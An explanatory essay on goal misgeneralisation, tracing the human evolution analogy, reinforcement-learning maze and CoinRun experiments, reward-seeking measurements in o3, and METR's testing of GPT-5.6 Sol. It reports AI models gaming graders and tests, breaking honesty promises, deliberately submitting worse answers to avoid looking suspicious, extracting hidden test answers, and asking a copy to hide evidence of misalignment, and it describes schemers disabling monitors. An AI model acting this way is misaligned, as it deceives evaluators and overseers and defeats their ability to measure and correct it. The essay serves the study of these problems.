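Some critics go further and say that evolution had no goal, so nobody can have failed to achieve it. They are right about evolution, but the argument requires only that selection kept traits that spread genes and that the resulting minds want other things. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more than this. They called the comparison an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, and did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One example shows that a mismatch can happen, but not how often it will.

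Developers, unlike natural selection, have intentions, and the objective they write down may not capture what they want. The system may also learn a goal that differs from the written objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the first problem goal misspecification and the second goal misgeneralisation. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Human evolution is an analogy only for misgeneralisation, because nobody chose inclusive fitness as a stand-in for some other aim.

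In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the desire many people have for children doesn't show that selection came close enough to making them want what it selected for. They note that hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible, and that sperm banks have to pay their donors. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and makes the child immune to disease. They expect most parents would eventually welcome it, which would show that parents want children rather than copies of their DNA.

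Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about the parents, but that leaves open how harmful a near miss would be. For most of history, wanting sex and loving one's children was close enough to wanting genetic fitness that people filled the world. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the gap between our desires and what we were selected for widens as technology offers new ways to get what we want. They argue that if AI systems cared about friendliness the way people care about genetic fitness, the systems would eventually invent a way to get what they wanted without being friendly, as people invented birth control to have sex without reproducing.

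### Why a substitute can win

A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to hoard them. It could in principle hoard them as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring, but its ancestors had to survive many winters before any of them had a brain capable of such a plan. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent similarly strengthens whatever improves results soonest. They suspect this is why chatbots flatter people, even people who are losing touch with reality.

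Substitute goals also require less reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Early humans also could not have inferred from what they saw that genes existed, so to give them the goal of spreading their genes, selection would have had to build that knowledge into their brains.

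Language models differ from early humans on this last point because they learn from text that describes what people want, often in detail. Selection for pleasing people therefore need not rely on a crude substitute. But the text also describes how developers test and reward AI systems, so a model can learn what pleases the tester as easily as what helps the user.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that another difference makes AI less likely than humans to be genuinely friendly. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and has to specify a whole brain. They think a few genes that made people genuinely friendly were a simpler way to make them look friendly than detailed instructions for pretending. Gradient descent sets billions of parameters directly, so it has room for a vast number of separate habits of looking friendly.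 This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. It also weakens their original argument, because the more the two processes differ, the less we can infer about AI from human evolution in either direction.

### Evolution and learning in one lifetime

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope thinks the analogy compares the wrong processes. Genes build a brain that learns, and much of what a person wants comes from that learning. On this view, the genome corresponds to the programmers' choice of network, learning rule and reward, and a person's upbringing corresponds to training. Gradient descent adjusts the network after every batch of examples, whereas selection never adjusted an adult's values.

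*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) mainly disputes a prediction about abilities, which holds that training will create an inner process that improves much faster than the training itself, as human culture outpaced genetic change. Pope replied that developers could repeat what happened to humans only by building an inner learner whose objective left out human values, giving it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and leaving it unsupervised. He compared evolution to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps, whose accidents are no evidence about other carmakers. In a discussion under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he said that the two cases look alike but have completely different causes.

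Pope is right that contraception is poor evidence about ordinary training, but learned goals can differ from the reward even within a single lifetime, when the reward acts directly on the learner. The brain's reward system helps a child learn to love her grandmother and to like cake, and she then wants her grandmother and the cake, not activity in her reward system.

Developers can also check for mismatches before releasing a system by putting it in unfamiliar situations and training it again if it behaves badly. No comparable process tested early humans in a world with contraceptives and then altered their brains. Such testing is the best reason to expect AI to turn out better than the analogy suggests, but it works only if developers think of the right situations and the system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

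*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that we need not worry about AI systems wanting to enslave or exterminate us, because natural selection made organisms selfish, whereas AI is selected for being useful and so tends to become submissive and sycophantic. The paper identifies a different danger, that chatbots will confirm people's delusions, and cites cases of psychosis and suicide. This may be right about current chatbots, but it infers what a system will want from what people select it for, and according to the argument from evolution, this inference can fail.

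### Coins, gems and mazes

The first experiments on this question used simple video games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

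*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way picked up the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The trained agent's small advantage is weak evidence of partial success, since it could have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The fault was easy to correct. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that when coins could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, agents learned to collect them wherever they were. But the researchers knew what the agents had confused with the coin, whereas developers of larger systems may not know what to vary.

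In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had not distinguished colour from shape, so neither choice was a mistake. In a third test, agents earned rewards only for opening chests and had trained in mazes with half as many keys as chests. When keys were plentiful, the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

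These experiments show what Langosco and colleagues call a behavioural objective, the objective an agent appears to pursue. The agent might run to the right because it represents a goal or out of habit. The finding holds either way, because it requires only that the agent stayed competent while its behaviour stopped serving the reward.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to measuring something like preferences. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. If an agent has consistent preferences, a score for each object should predict which of any two the agent will choose more often.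 Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted 89.7 per cent of the others, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

After training on a second target, the agents also remained attracted to features of the first, even features the second lacked. Reversing the order of the training stages could leave an agent with different preferences. A system's goals may therefore depend on its whole training history and not just on its latest objective. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent went for the colour, so it is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. The scores summarise behaviour too, but a rule as simple as "run to the right" could not produce such consistent choices among unfamiliar objects.

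### Which motives training would reinforce

The CoinRun agents ran past the coin that would have earned them the reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives a general explanation for such cases. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and this can shape a system that never represents the reward. Turner called a system a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably take the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without the reward.

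Turner later limited his claim to a family of methods that includes policy gradient. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer gwern had argued with him that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A program that learns to predict reward and then plans to maximize it seems a clear case. Turner has also conceded that language models differ from the systems he had in mind, because they are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any tendency to think about them.

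In Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's "behavioral selection model", the unit of selection is the cognitive pattern, meaning anything inside a system that can drive its actions. They ask whether the actions a pattern causes during training tend to give it influence after the system's release. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that would do well. Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence after release, for its own sake. Schemers want something else in the long term and behave well in training to gain the power to get it later. Kludges are collections of narrower wants that training happened to reward, such as passing tests and flattering users.

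At their best, all three behave identically in training. By the replicator equation, patterns with equal rewards keep the ratio they started with, so selection favours none of them and the outcome depends on which was common at the start. But small differences in reward would matter. Suppose that a kludge drives 90 per cent of a system's actions and earns 0.9 on average, while a reward-seeking pattern drives the other 10 per cent and earns 1.0. After about 22 units of time they would be equally common, and the reward-seeker would then dominate. Real networks fit this model less neatly, because their patterns share parameters.

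A system's motives affect how it behaves after release. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. According to the follow-up post, the model leaves out how a system might change its goals by reflecting on them, which could be the main influence. It also leaves out culture, which explains much of what people want and may come to affect AI systems that communicate and remember. The model is therefore more useful for listing possible motives than for predicting which one a system will have.

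### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell these motives apart, researchers need a situation in which the motives lead to different actions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such situations by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

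They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, a model had promised to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

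The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In coding tests, the models also moved towards whatever style they believed the grader preferred, and they did so more as training went on. How they responded when other parties disagreed, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone.

The method resembles Dickinson's experiments, in which he changed the value of the food to see whether rats still pressed the lever. A model with only a fixed habit of finishing tasks would have broken its promise equally often in both conditions, so the results are better evidence about goals than anything from CoinRun. But they don't show whether the late version wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both.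 They also don't show how the finished o3 would behave after safety training.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the effect of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, for example by cheating on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to reward-hack. They cite a 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. Cheating learned on one task may therefore develop into a more general tendency, much as first-stage preferences persisted in Brown and Young's mazes.

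Models sometimes state such motives. Højmark and colleagues describe an incident from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But stated reasoning is an incomplete guide to motive. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to please them in 39 to 42 per cent, so they sometimes acted to please a grader without mentioning one.

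### Cheating on METR's tests

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. There are over 100 tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its early submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

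| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The estimate varies more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule, and METR does not consider any of these figures robust. They show that the model behaved in ways the tasks did not allow, but not why, since a fitness-seeker, a schemer or a kludge could each have copied the hidden answer. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which makes it even harder to infer a fixed goal from the cheating rate.

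METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. If later models show far fewer faults, METR may become more concerned, because training could have taught them to avoid detection without removing the tendencies behind the faults. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.
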